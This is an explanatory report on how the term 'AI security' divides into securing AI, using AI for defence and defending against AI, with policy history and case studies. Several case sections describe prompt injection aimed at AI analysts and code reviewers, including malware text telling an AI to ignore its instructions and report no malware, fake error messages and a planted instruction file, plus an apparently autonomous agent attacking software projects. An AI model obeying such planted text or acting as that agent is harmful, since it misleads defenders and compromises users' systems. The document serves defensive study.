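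Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known for work on China's internet filtering system, proposed another scheme in a 2020 book on AI security. Fang observes that any new technology can improve security but can also create security problems. The problems are "inherent" if they threaten the technology itself and "derived" if they cause harm elsewhere. A poisoned diagnostic model has an inherent problem, while a self-driving car that injures a pedestrian creates a derived one.

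| Scheme | Security of AI | Security with AI | Security from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2018 | Part of "risks" | "Applications" | Part of "risks" |
| ETSI, 2019 | Securing AI from attack | Using AI to enhance security | Mitigating against AI |
| ENISA, 2020 | Cybersecurity for AI | AI to support cybersecurity | Malicious use of AI |
| Fang, 2020 | Inherent security | AI that assists security, including AI that assists attackers | Derived security |
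| NIST, 2025 | Secure | Defend | Thwart |

The schemes agree fairly well about protecting AI systems and using AI for defense, but they differ most about security from AI. ENISA and NIST include only harm that people do with AI. ETSI also allows for cases where the AI itself is the problem, and CAICT includes effects on society that no security team could prevent.

Fang's scheme also differs in grouping attackers' use of AI with defenders' use of it. This grouping makes sense for someone studying what AI can do, since a model that finds a software flaw for a defender can find the same flaw for an attacker. It would be less convenient for a hospital, which might want to buy AI for its defenders but needs protection from criminals who use AI.

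### Languages with one word for safety and security

Chinese speakers normally use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", which English speakers can separate even if they disagree about where the boundary lies. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, national security is *guojia anquan*, and cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*. The usual Chinese term for AI safety, *rengong zhineng anquan*, is also the usual term for AI security.

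German also uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. *Verkehrssicherheit* is road safety and *IT-Sicherheit* is computer security, so *KI-Sicherheit* can mean either AI safety or AI security. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a literal German translation of the name would have stayed the same.

The Chinese term covers more than the English one because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, "security from AI" suggests protection against attackers, and people have to stretch it to cover a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian through its own error. *Anquan* ordinarily includes such accidents, which helps explain why Fang and CAICT could cover them in works on "AI security". An English translator has to choose one of the two words for the title, and either will mislead some readers about the contents.

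Having one word for both safety and security mainly affects how much harm without an attacker the umbrella term covers. People can still distinguish the two. German engineers write of *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *Informationssicherheit* (information security), and many borrow the English words. The shared word isn't the reason the umbrella term exists, since ETSI, ENISA and NIST all developed their schemes in English.

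### The umbrella in US policy

#### Security "with and in" AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14144, signed on January 16, 2025, contained a section headed "Promoting Security with and in Artificial Intelligence". "With" corresponds to using AI for security, and "in" to the security of AI itself. Biden ordered a pilot program on using AI to defend energy infrastructure and a Pentagon program on using advanced models for cyber defense. The section also called for research on subjects such as how to design secure AI systems.

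Five months later, President Trump's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14306, kept the section's heading but removed both programs and the list of research topics. Agencies still had to make existing data for cyber defense research available to academics as far as possible, and to include flaws in AI software in their normal handling of vulnerabilities. The first instruction belongs mostly to security with AI, because the data could help researchers train defensive tools, and the second is security of AI.

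The heading is a good example of covering two meanings without confusing them. Because of its two extra words, readers know from the start to expect both. It was also accurate under both presidents, although the section's introduction mentions only what AI can do for cyber defense.

#### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed his next major order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. Its Federal Register title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no preposition to show which sense of "security" is meant. The order's main provisions fall under all three senses.

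| Provision | Sense |
|---|---|
| Expand AI-enabled defensive tools, and help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools | Security with AI |
| Set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Mainly security with AI |
| Test the cyber capabilities of advanced models in a classified process | Mainly security from AI |
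| Choose trusted partners to receive the most capable models early, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure | Security with AI |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Security from AI |
| Protect models that developers voluntarily share with the government before release | Security of AI |

Two further provisions direct officials to prioritize defending military and national security systems. They don't mention AI, but they come under the heading "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI", which suggests that they are meant to protect those systems from attackers who use AI.

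Security of AI gets the least attention. The order's policy statement includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft, and that property could include model weights. But the only later provision that clearly protects models applies to the voluntary testing program, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. No provision requires developers to protect the copies they keep.

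The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as part of an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. The briefing's example of AI security is "protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks". This is a standard definition, but it covers the smallest part of the order. It better describes a memorandum Trump signed three days later, which told officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI technologies.

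The briefing also describes the clearinghouse as a center for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats". The order refers to software vulnerabilities and does not require that they involve AI. The clearinghouse could handle a flaw in a hospital's payroll database, for example, but a reader of the briefing might expect it to handle only flaws in AI systems or threats from them.

One provision, ambiguous even in the original, requires officials to look for grant money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". The phrase could mean using advanced AI to detect vulnerabilities or detecting vulnerabilities in advanced AI. The first reading fits the surrounding provisions better, but a laboratory that tests language models for hidden backdoors could apply in good faith. The Congressional Research Service shortens the phrase to "AI vulnerability detection", which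 is also ambiguous.

The three kinds of security can also affect one another. The Congressional Research Service warns that if federal systems hold sensitive details about AI models, those systems could become a target. The government would collect these details largely to learn what the models could do in an attack. A program for security from AI would then create a problem of security of AI, which may be a reason for one office to consider both.

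### From "AI" to "SI"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), changed the name but not what it refers to. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), which quotes the definition. That covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it would include the hospital's spam filter.

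Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new name applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts or grants. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions remain the same for now, but organizations that manage AI risks have a new terminology problem. For example, a hospital with an existing federal grant for "AI security" may now receive letters about "SI security" from its funding agency.

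The order quickly changed the names of federal bodies and documents:

- The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center.
- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.
- NIST's general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, became NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The agency last modified it the day after Trump signed the order.
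- The taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues published in 2025 as NIST AI 100-2 has a new number, SP 2400-102, in the draft of November 2026. The draft's summary refers to "the security of SI systems", but its official keywords still include "artificial intelligence".

The change is incomplete. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same, except when referring to a model at or near real superintelligence.

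Replacing "AI" with "SI" does not clarify the term, because it still leaves out how the two nouns are related. "SI security" can still mean protecting SI systems, using them for protection or protecting people from them. Similarly, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on "SI incidents", which include both cyberattacks on SI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A hospital that reported "one SI incident this month" might mean that someone had attacked its booking agent, or that the agent had harmed a patient without any attack.

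The new name also adds a source of confusion. Outside the federal government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so "Super Intelligence security" could suggest protection from such an intellect. The NSA's center mainly protects ordinary AI systems from attackers. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense. Under the federal definition, which includes spam filters, the same ban would also apply to ordinary AI systems.

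### Shared staff, budgets and adversaries

Despite these problems, there are practical reasons to keep one name for all three. Most organizations do not have a separate security department for each. The hospital probably has one head of security, who is responsible for protecting the diagnostic model, running the network tool and stopping scam messages written by AI, and pays for all of it from one budget. Barbara Cuthill, who helped write NIST's draft, said that the focus areas reflect different ways AI comes to an organization's attention, but "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three".

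A common heading makes it easier to compare these tasks. Suppose the hospital's head of security has a budget of $300,000. Trial attacks on the booking agent, a better network tool and training against fake voice messages would each cost $150,000, so the hospital can afford only two. If three people wrote separate plans, each could reasonably call their own project urgent, and nobody would have to decide which one to drop. Security chiefs told NIST that they were already busy with current operations and could use help setting priorities.

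The adversaries may also be the same. A ransomware gang could use a language model to write a convincing email to a clerk, steal the clerk's password, and then poison the data the network tool learns from. The email is a problem of security from AI, the tool is meant to provide security with AI, and the poisoning is an attack on the AI itself. Three separate teams might each see only one part of the attack and think it harmless.

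These arguments are weaker for some of the work. NIST heard that cybersecurity and AI specialists have little training in common, play different roles in managing risk and use different terms, and that organizations are often unclear about who is responsible for AI risk. Supporters of a single name could answer that it would help bring the specialists together, and one of NIST's stated aims is to improve communication between them. But a firewall engineer would still have to learn how poisoned data changes a model. And the point about adversaries doesn't apply to a booking agent that cancels appointments by mistake, because there is no adversary.

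The main objection to using one name for all three is that such a broad term doesn't guide any decision. If the hospital's board voted to increase spending on AI security by 10%, the head of security could spend all the money on the network tool and leave the diagnostic model unprotected. The board would have no grounds to complain, since the purchase would fit the wording of its decision. Baldwin made a similar objection to very broad uses of "national security".

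Supporters can reply that a broad name can be useful without guiding decisions. "Medicine" is a useful name for what doctors study, even though it doesn't help them choose a prescription. People make those decisions using the narrower categories under it. NIST's draft pairs each of its 106 outcomes with each of three focus areas, which gives an organization 318 places to ask what it should do and how soon.

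This reply works for NIST because its readers see the divisions together with the heading. It works less well for a budget line, a job advertisement or the title of an executive order, where the heading often appears alone. Someone who saw only the title of Order 14409 could easily expect it to be mainly about protecting AI systems. The broad term is therefore a reasonable name for a conference or handbook that then divides the subject, but a poor way to state what an organization has bought or promised. Schneier's advice that researchers work out which topic they are studying supports this, since they would not need to do so if the term "AI security" already made the topic clear.

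## Cases that fall on both sides of the boundary

Some cases involve both security of AI, which means defending AI systems, and security with AI, which means using AI as a defense. Attackers can target a defensive tool that is itself a model, and a company can use one model to guard another. One could still argue that the distinction divides tasks cleanly, even if it doesn't divide products, teams or incidents. That claim holds up well in some cases and needs amending in others.

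### Early attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors

Much of the early research on attacking models concerned models that were themselves used for defense, such as spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers learned to fool the first spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When programmers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks.

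Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between the filter and the spammer. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, if only because it makes the advertisement less persuasive. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the message through:

minimize ΣWᵢ, subject to ΣΔᵢ ≥ gap

Here Wᵢ is the cost of change i, and Δᵢ is how much that change lowers the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The gap is how far the original message is above the filter's threshold on the same scale. If the lowest total cost of the changes is more than the spammer would gain, the spammer leaves the message alone.

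Suppose the hospital's filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam exceed 10 to 1, and it gives an advertisement for fake pills odds of 200 to 1. Each word the spammer adds that is five times as common in genuine mail as in spam divides those odds by 5. Two such words lower them to 8 to 1, so the filter lets the message through.

Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that expected the spammer to make the lowest-cost successful changes. In their experiments, which covered only spam, the filter could greatly outperform an ordinary one. They assumed that each side knew the other's costs, but acknowledged that this was unlikely in practice.

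Two years later, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave a more general classification of attacks, with a network intrusion detector as the main example. An attacker can tamper with the detector's training or probe the trained detector for mistakes. The attacker may want to slip one intrusion past it, or to cause so many errors that the staff switch it off.

Barreno and colleagues used "attack" only for an attempt to mislead or disable a learning system, and "intrusion" for an attempt to compromise a computer system, such as the network behind the detector. In their terms, an intruder who sends the hospital's network tool odd traffic for weeks is attacking the tool, and the break-in that follows is an intrusion.

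Some of the same researchers then tried such an attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues report that they could make the filter useless by controlling only 1% of the messages it learned from. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular messages. A bidder for a hospital contract, for example, might use this to keep a competitor's offer out of the purchasing office's inbox.

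These researchers were studying the security of AI tools that people had built to protect other systems. This shared origin helps explain why "AI security" came to mean both protecting AI and using AI for protection, but the two are still separate subjects. Dalvi and colleagues already gave examples that had little to do with defending computers, such as merchants who kept changing their websites to confuse price comparison programs. Later work on stop signs and X-rays also concerns models that aren't used for security.

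### A malware classifier that accepted malware

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber showed how to get malicious programs past an antivirus product from Cylance, which used a neural network to judge whether a program was harmful. An attacker only had to add certain text to the file, without rewriting the malware. Skylight Cyber reported that this worked on about 85% of the malicious files it tried, while Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, said the bypass took little effort in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

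Cylance released a patch three days after learning of the problem and described the flaw as "fully remediated". CERT/CC expected the patch to block the specific text Skylight Cyber had used, but thought the model could almost certainly still be fooled in other ways because of the features it still relied on. It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, rather than from testing the patched product.

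CERT/CC advised organizations that used such products to add another layer of detection, for example on the email server. It advised the companies that made them to keep using traditional methods, such as lists of known malware, alongside their models, and to test the models with published tools for generating misleading inputs.

The two sets of advice call for different work. A hospital could add a filter to its email server without knowing anything about neural networks, but it had to leave strengthening the model to Cylance, which couldn't install the hospital's filter. Both tasks concern the same flaw in the same product, but they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between security of AI and security with AI.

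### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security analysts now use language models to read suspicious programs, and some malware contains text meant for those models. *In the Wild* (2025), from the security company Check Point's research group, describes a June 2025 malware prototype containing instructions for any AI reading it to forget its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the prototype on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the instructions.

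A later trick is meant to make a language model refuse to analyze a file rather than misjudge it. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, relays a report of spyware that opens with a code comment about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips comments when it runs the code, but a model that reads the file from the top may refuse to continue before it reaches the spyware. Conventional methods, such as matching files against known patterns, still work.

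A more elaborate example appeared the same month in a program for Apple computers that researchers linked to North Korea. It contained 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions and memory errors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*. The messages were meant to make an AI analyst give up by making its own tools appear to be failing. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight*, the original analysis, examines how the messages imitate an analysis tool's own text but reports no test of whether they work.

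Defenders can weaken these attacks without changing the model. If the model refuses to analyze a file or returns no verdict, ordinary software can hold the file for a person to check. The hospital would also hold some harmless files, such as a lecture on radiation poisoning, but malware could no longer get through just by keeping the model from giving a verdict.

#### Misleading comments in code

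Programmers also use language models to review code, and attackers have tried to mislead these models with false assurances. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short programs, each with one security flaw, and added comments to them, including false ones such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. The share of flaws each model found changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. But Thornton wrote the comments in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising them until one worked.

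In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs other people's code on its network, found a script containing thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that it was harmless. Its researchers inserted similar notices into 100 scripts they already knew to be malicious or abusive (*Threat report*, 2026). Twenty notices reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Of the other six models, four caught more scripts than they had without notices, one caught the same number and one caught slightly fewer. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models caught more than they had with none, apparently because so many assurances looked suspicious.

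Cloudflare stresses another result, that average detection fell from 67% to 53% when the notices made up less than 1% of a file. File size may explain much of that drop. A few notices are most likely to make up such a small share when the file is very large, and the models caught only about 18% of malicious scripts over three megabytes even without notices. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

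The two studies also differ on whether deleting comments before the model sees the code is a good remedy. Cloudflare recommends it, but Thornton found that it made weaker models miss more flaws, since accurate comments help a reader understand a program. This may be because Cloudflare's models were judging whether a script was malicious, while Thornton's were looking for mistakes.

Thornton got the best results by giving the model a list of warnings from a conventional code scanner. This raised detection to 96.9%, but the test favored the method because Thornton had included only flaws that such scanners can detect. If the finding holds more widely, a conventional tool can help protect an AI tool that protects conventional code.

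### AI that guards AI

A company can also use one AI model to protect another, which fits both meanings of "AI security". The hospital might run a chatbot on its website and have a second, smaller model check each message before the chatbot reads it. The second model scores how likely the message is to be an attack, and ordinary software blocks any message that scores above a threshold.

A guard adds less if it shares the chatbot's weaknesses. Suppose the chatbot would obey 5% of attackers' messages and the guard misses 10%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of the attacks succeed. But if any wording that fools the chatbot also fools the guard, 5% succeed, the same as without a guard.

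In February 2026, an AI code reviewer ended up protecting other AI sessions. Sharma (2026) describes in *hackerbot-claw* how an automated account proposed changes to a software project called ambient-code/platform. One change replaced a file of standing instructions that the coding assistant Claude Code reads whenever it works on the project. The new instructions were to alter the project's front page and post a comment approving the change.

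The project used a Claude model to review proposed changes, and the model loaded the attacker's file as if it were the project's own. The model detected the trick, refused to follow the file's instructions, and warned in its review that every later session would load them if the project accepted the change. The attacker then tried a subtler version disguised as review guidelines, and the model refused to follow that too.

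Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection for this kind of automated process, but the account relies on the project's own logs. It also credits a second defense. The project allowed the reviewer to use only a few commands, so it couldn't have changed any files even if it had followed the instructions. But one of those commands posted comments, so the reviewer could still have posted the false approval, and a hurried programmer might have acted on it.

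The reviewer protected other sessions but was also a target, so anyone who relies on such a model has the separate task of protecting it from the text it reads. A third model added to protect the reviewer would need protection too. At some point the project has to rely on something other than another model, such as a short list of permitted commands or a person who approves the change.

### Ordinary flaws in AI products

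Some weaknesses in AI products are unrelated to how models learn or respond. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, for example, receives requests over a network and passes them to a model. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two flaws that an engineer at the security consultancy Trail of Bits found in how Triton handled web requests. A remote attacker could use either flaw to corrupt the server's memory.

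The engineer was practicing with static analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The tools flagged possible problems, and the engineer worked out by hand that an attacker could exploit them. The same approach would work on a payroll server. Triton's flaws would matter to a hospital because the diagnostic model might run on Triton, but the flaws did not involve the model's weights.

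Another example looks more like an attack on a model. The program vLLM also runs language models for other software. NIST's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalog of software flaws, records that an attacker could take control of a vLLM server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Programmers had written one of vLLM's security checks as an "assert" statement, which the Python language skips in its faster "optimized" mode.

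A hospital that downloaded a stranger's model could therefore face two dangers. The weights might contain a backdoor that made the model miss certain tumors, or the download might exploit the flaw in vLLM to run the attacker's code on the server. Updating vLLM to version 0.22.0 removes the flaw but not a backdoor, which the hospital would have to look for by testing the model. Updating software and testing models require different skills, although the hospital would probably give both jobs to the same person.

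The flaws in Triton and vLLM count as AI security problems for people who define AI security by the asset under attack, but not for those who define it by the method of attack, because exploiting the flaws doesn't depend on anything a model has learned.

### AI tools that find flaws in AI software

AI can also look for ordinary flaws of this sort. Trend Micro, which sells security products, says its AI research tool has found 21 cataloged flaws in AI software since mid-2025, including flaws in software from NVIDIA and Tencent and in MLflow, a program for managing models. The count comes from a page promoting the tool, so it is poor evidence of how well the tool works or how much of the work people did. It does show that companies use AI to look for flaws in the software that AI systems run on.

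The same kind of work can concern software that has no special link to AI. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier quotes the company AISLE, whose AI system found all twelve of the new flaws that OpenSSL announced on January 27, 2026. OpenSSL is a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. AISLE titled its post "What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works", using "AI security research" to mean security research that an AI does.

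The work on OpenSSL is security with AI. Searching NVIDIA's AI software in the same way is also security of AI, because the flaws are in software that runs models. The same researcher could do both searches using identical methods.

OpenSSL also raises the question of how much software belongs to an AI system. The hospital might use it to encrypt both its chatbot's conversations with patients and the salaries in its payroll database. If all the software a model depends on counted as AI, security of AI would include most of computer security. It seems better to classify the work by what a person is trying to protect. AISLE was examining a general encryption library, but a technician who updates OpenSSL on the chatbot's server to protect the chatbot is working on security of AI.

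### Sorting the cases

The table below shows what needs protecting in each case, from what, and by what means. A case that involved two tasks has a row for each.

| Case and task | What needs protecting? | From what? | By what means? | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019: repairing the classifier | The classifier's verdicts | Files altered to look harmless | Tamper checks, changes to the model, trial attacks | Security of AI |
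| Cylance, 2019: keeping malware out | The hospital's computers | Malware | The classifier and a filter on the email server | Security with AI, plus conventional security |
| Planted text, 2025–2026: protecting AI analysts | The AI analyst's judgment | Text in the malware | Human checks after a refusal, conventional scanners | Security of AI |
| Code reviewer, February 2026: checking new instructions | Later sessions of a coding assistant | Instructions planted by an attacker | A model that reads each proposed change | Both |
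| Triton, 2025, and vLLM, 2026: finding and fixing code flaws | Servers that run models | Intruders | Code analysis, manual work, software updates | Security of AI, by asset |
| Trend Micro's tool, since mid-2025: searching AI software | Software that runs or manages models | Intruders | An AI tool working with people | Both |
| OpenSSL, January 2026: searching the library | A general encryption library | Intruders | An AI tool | Security with AI |

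Two of the tasks belong under both headings, because the headings describe roles that AI plays and AI can play both in one task. When one model checks the instructions for another, the same work both protects AI and uses AI. The questions still have clear answers, because the second model is what needs protecting and the first is the means of protecting it.

Most of the other tasks fall clearly on one side of the boundary, and the distinction is useful. Repairing Cylance's classifier required knowing how the model classified files, but adding an email filter did not. If the hospital had put both jobs under one heading, it might have assumed that installing the patch was enough, or that the email filter made the patch unnecessary.

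Products are much harder to divide. Cylance's classifier was both a security tool and an AI system, so describing it as only one would be incomplete. Many organizations also choose an antivirus product, code reviewer or network monitor as a unit, and its maker decides how the parts fit together.

Teams don't follow the boundary closely either. The engineer who found the flaws in Triton used conventional methods but had the job title "AI/ML security engineer" (ML stands for machine learning). An AI company's servers need this work as much as its models need protection from prompt injection, so a job title containing "AI security" is a poor guide to what its holder does on a given day.

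The attack on the code reviewer may fall into all three categories. It was part of a wider campaign against projects from Microsoft, DataDog and others, which InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) dates to the last week of February. The account responsible called itself an autonomous agent running on a Claude model. If that was true, defending against it was security from AI. Protecting the code reviewer was security of AI, and relying on the reviewer to protect the project was security with AI.

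Most of the campaign's successes had nothing to do with the reviewer. The account exploited careless settings, a familiar kind of weakness, to get several projects' automated processes to run its code. Sharma's article says in one passage that this worked on at least four projects and in another that it worked on at least six, out of at least seven targets. In the worst case, the attacker stole a credential from the makers of Trivy, a popular program for finding security flaws, and used it to take over the project and delete years of releases. The attack on the reviewer was the only one that clearly failed, so an investigation of only the "AI" part of the campaign would have missed the attacks that worked.

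### Protecting the tool and the network behind it

A critic could accept this sorting and still think it artificial for defensive tools. Attackers fool a malware classifier to get malware onto a computer, and the hospital pays for the classifier to stop them. A more robust classifier means fewer infected computers, so securing the tool and securing the network look like one task with one measure of success.

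The arithmetic partly supports the critic. Suppose 85% of an attacker's files get past the classifier, the rate that Skylight Cyber reported, and 20% get past a separate filter on the email server. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is the product of these rates, or 17%. Halving either rate would cut this to 8.5%, so the hospital would benefit equally from either improvement.

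Different people still have to handle the two shares. The hospital can improve its email filter this week, but only the classifier's developer can change the model. Fixing the model also won't clean computers that malware has already reached. Someone has to find and clean those, and the work would be the same if the malware had arrived on a USB stick.

Barreno and colleagues distinguished between an attack and an intrusion, and either can happen without the other. An intruder who logs in with a nurse's password may get past the network tool without tampering with it. An attacker could also flood the tool with traffic that sets off false alarms until the staff turn it off, without ever trying to break in. A team that looked only for intruders would then find none and might conclude that all was well, although the hospital had lost its monitoring.

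The two problems also call for different checks. To look for intruders, the staff can search the network's logs for unfamiliar machines or logins. To find out whether someone has corrupted the tool, Barreno and colleagues suggest keeping a set of test cases, including known intrusions and variants of them, and running the tool on it after each round of training. If the tool misses far more than it should, someone may have tampered with what it learned. A normal network inspection would not include this test. Barreno and colleagues called their proposed defenses speculative.

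A NIST profile by Megas and colleagues covers both securing AI systems and using AI for defense, but NIST is also preparing a separate set of controls for securing AI systems.

The critic is right about some decisions. Lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a file makes it catch more malware, both disguised and ordinary, but also causes more false alarms. It would make no sense to split that choice between two teams. The decision to buy the tool is similar. GAO warns that generative AI brings new risks that can expand the attack surface, so the hospital should include the cost of protecting a defensive tool when it considers the price.

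## What the ambiguity costs, and the wordings proposed instead

A hospital searching for "AI security" to price a defensive AI tool and the protection that tool needs might find vendors who disagree about what the term means. Palo Alto Networks calls securing AI systems "the true meaning" and labels "using AI for cybersecurity" a misuse. Badman and Kosinski at IBM define the term mainly as using AI for cybersecurity. Pearcy (2024), in *Security for AI vs. AI Security*, an article for the security company HiddenLayer, uses the term as IBM does and gives the protection of AI systems a different name.

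| Company | What it means by "AI security" | What it calls the other activity |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protecting AI systems | Using AI for cybersecurity |
| IBM | Using AI to improve an organization's defenses | Securing AI |
| HiddenLayer | Using AI to improve conventional defenses | Security for AI |

Marketing could explain some of this, if each company wants the popular term for its own products. IBM advertises AI-based security products on the same page as its definition, and Palo Alto Networks promotes a tool for tracking an organization's AI models. HiddenLayer doesn't fit the pattern, because it sells protection for AI systems but leaves the term to other companies, and it argues that many "traditional AI Security vendors" are bad at securing AI.

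The companies also struggle to keep to their own definitions. Pearcy's article uses "security for AI" to mean securing AI systems until the close, where it urges readers to assess their "AI security posture" and asks whether they are doing enough to secure their AI. Badman and Kosinski describe "AI security strategies" as plans for developing and managing AI systems, and recommend applying security controls to those systems. Palo Alto Networks is more consistent, but it accepts that people use the term in at least three contexts and that all three are real. Its label of "misuse" is therefore better read as a recommendation than as a description of how people use the term.

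### Figures that change meaning when quoted

Badman and Kosinski cite "a recent study" projecting that the "AI security market" will grow from $20.19 billion in 2023 to $141.64 billion by 2032. They introduce the projection by explaining that AI tools help organizations find and contain breaches faster, so it most likely counts spending on security products that use AI. A startup that tests models for backdoors could copy the sentence into a pitch, and investors would then think the $20 billion was spent on protecting AI.

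A statistic on the same page is even easier to misread. Badman and Kosinski write that "organizations without AI security" face an average cost of $5.36 million per data breach, compared with $4.04 million for those with limited AI security. These figures compare organizations that do and do not use AI in their defenses. They don't cover attacks on models, though a director worried about the hospital's diagnostic model might take them as a reason to protect it. They are also weak evidence that the tools save money, because organizations that can afford them may be better defended in other ways.

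These numbers come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, and all the AI results that Badman and Kosinski take from it are about using AI for defense. Their only figure on protecting AI comes from a separate IBM study, which found that organizations have secured only 24% of current generative AI projects. A presenter could combine the two on one slide as "Only 24% of AI projects are secured, and companies without AI security pay $5.36 million per breach." The audience would reasonably conclude that unprotected AI projects cause expensive breaches, which neither figure shows.

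The confusion seems to have entered when two words were reversed. Badman and Kosinski describe the organizations with the fastest response as having "extensive security AI and automation". The last noun in a compound normally names the kind of thing, so "security AI" is AI for security. In the next paragraph the phrase becomes "AI security", which also drops "automation", although plenty of automated security software involves no trained model.

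### One certificate for two skills

Training raises a similar problem, since an employer usually sees the name of a qualification before its contents. CompTIA, a company that runs exams for IT workers, offers a certificate called SecAI+. In its exam objectives, CompTIA (2025) gives these weights:

| Part of the exam | Share |
|---|---|
| Securing AI systems | 40% |
| AI-assisted security | 24% |
| AI governance, risk and compliance | 19% |
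| Basic AI concepts related to cybersecurity | 17% |

The exam therefore gives considerably more weight to security of AI than to security with AI. The part on basic concepts covers some of both. According to CompTIA's online summary, it also includes threats such as automated phishing, which fall under security from AI.

If every mark counted equally, a candidate could score 76% while getting everything about AI-assisted security wrong, or 60% while getting everything about securing AI systems wrong. Whether either candidate would pass depends on the pass mark. A hospital hiring someone to run its network tool would learn little from the certificate alone about how well the person knew AI-assisted security.

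CompTIA has done more than most to prevent this misunderstanding. It puts the two subjects under separate, clearly named headings and publishes their weights in the exam, so an employer who reads the outline can ask the right questions at an interview. Its advertising is less careful. In a flyer, CompTIA says that the exam covers skills "to defend against and leverage AI technologies", which leaves out protecting AI systems, the largest part of the exam, although CompTIA mentions it elsewhere in the flyer.

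### The White House task force and the missing agency

Unclear wording could do more damage if it determined which government agency was given a task, as at first appears to have happened in a recent American case.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it and that its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

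Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, wrote that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's "latest AI security project", the White House AI task force. CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids and water systems. Four weeks later, the White House was still leaving CISA out of its public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that without the agency the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

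CISA, which protects networks, is unlikely to have been left out because someone took "AI security" to mean protecting models. The White House evidently knew that the task force's work included CISA's field. *Trump Forms 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump listed critical infrastructure providers among the groups the task force would deal with. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on three areas of risk, the first of which was cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November members discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks.

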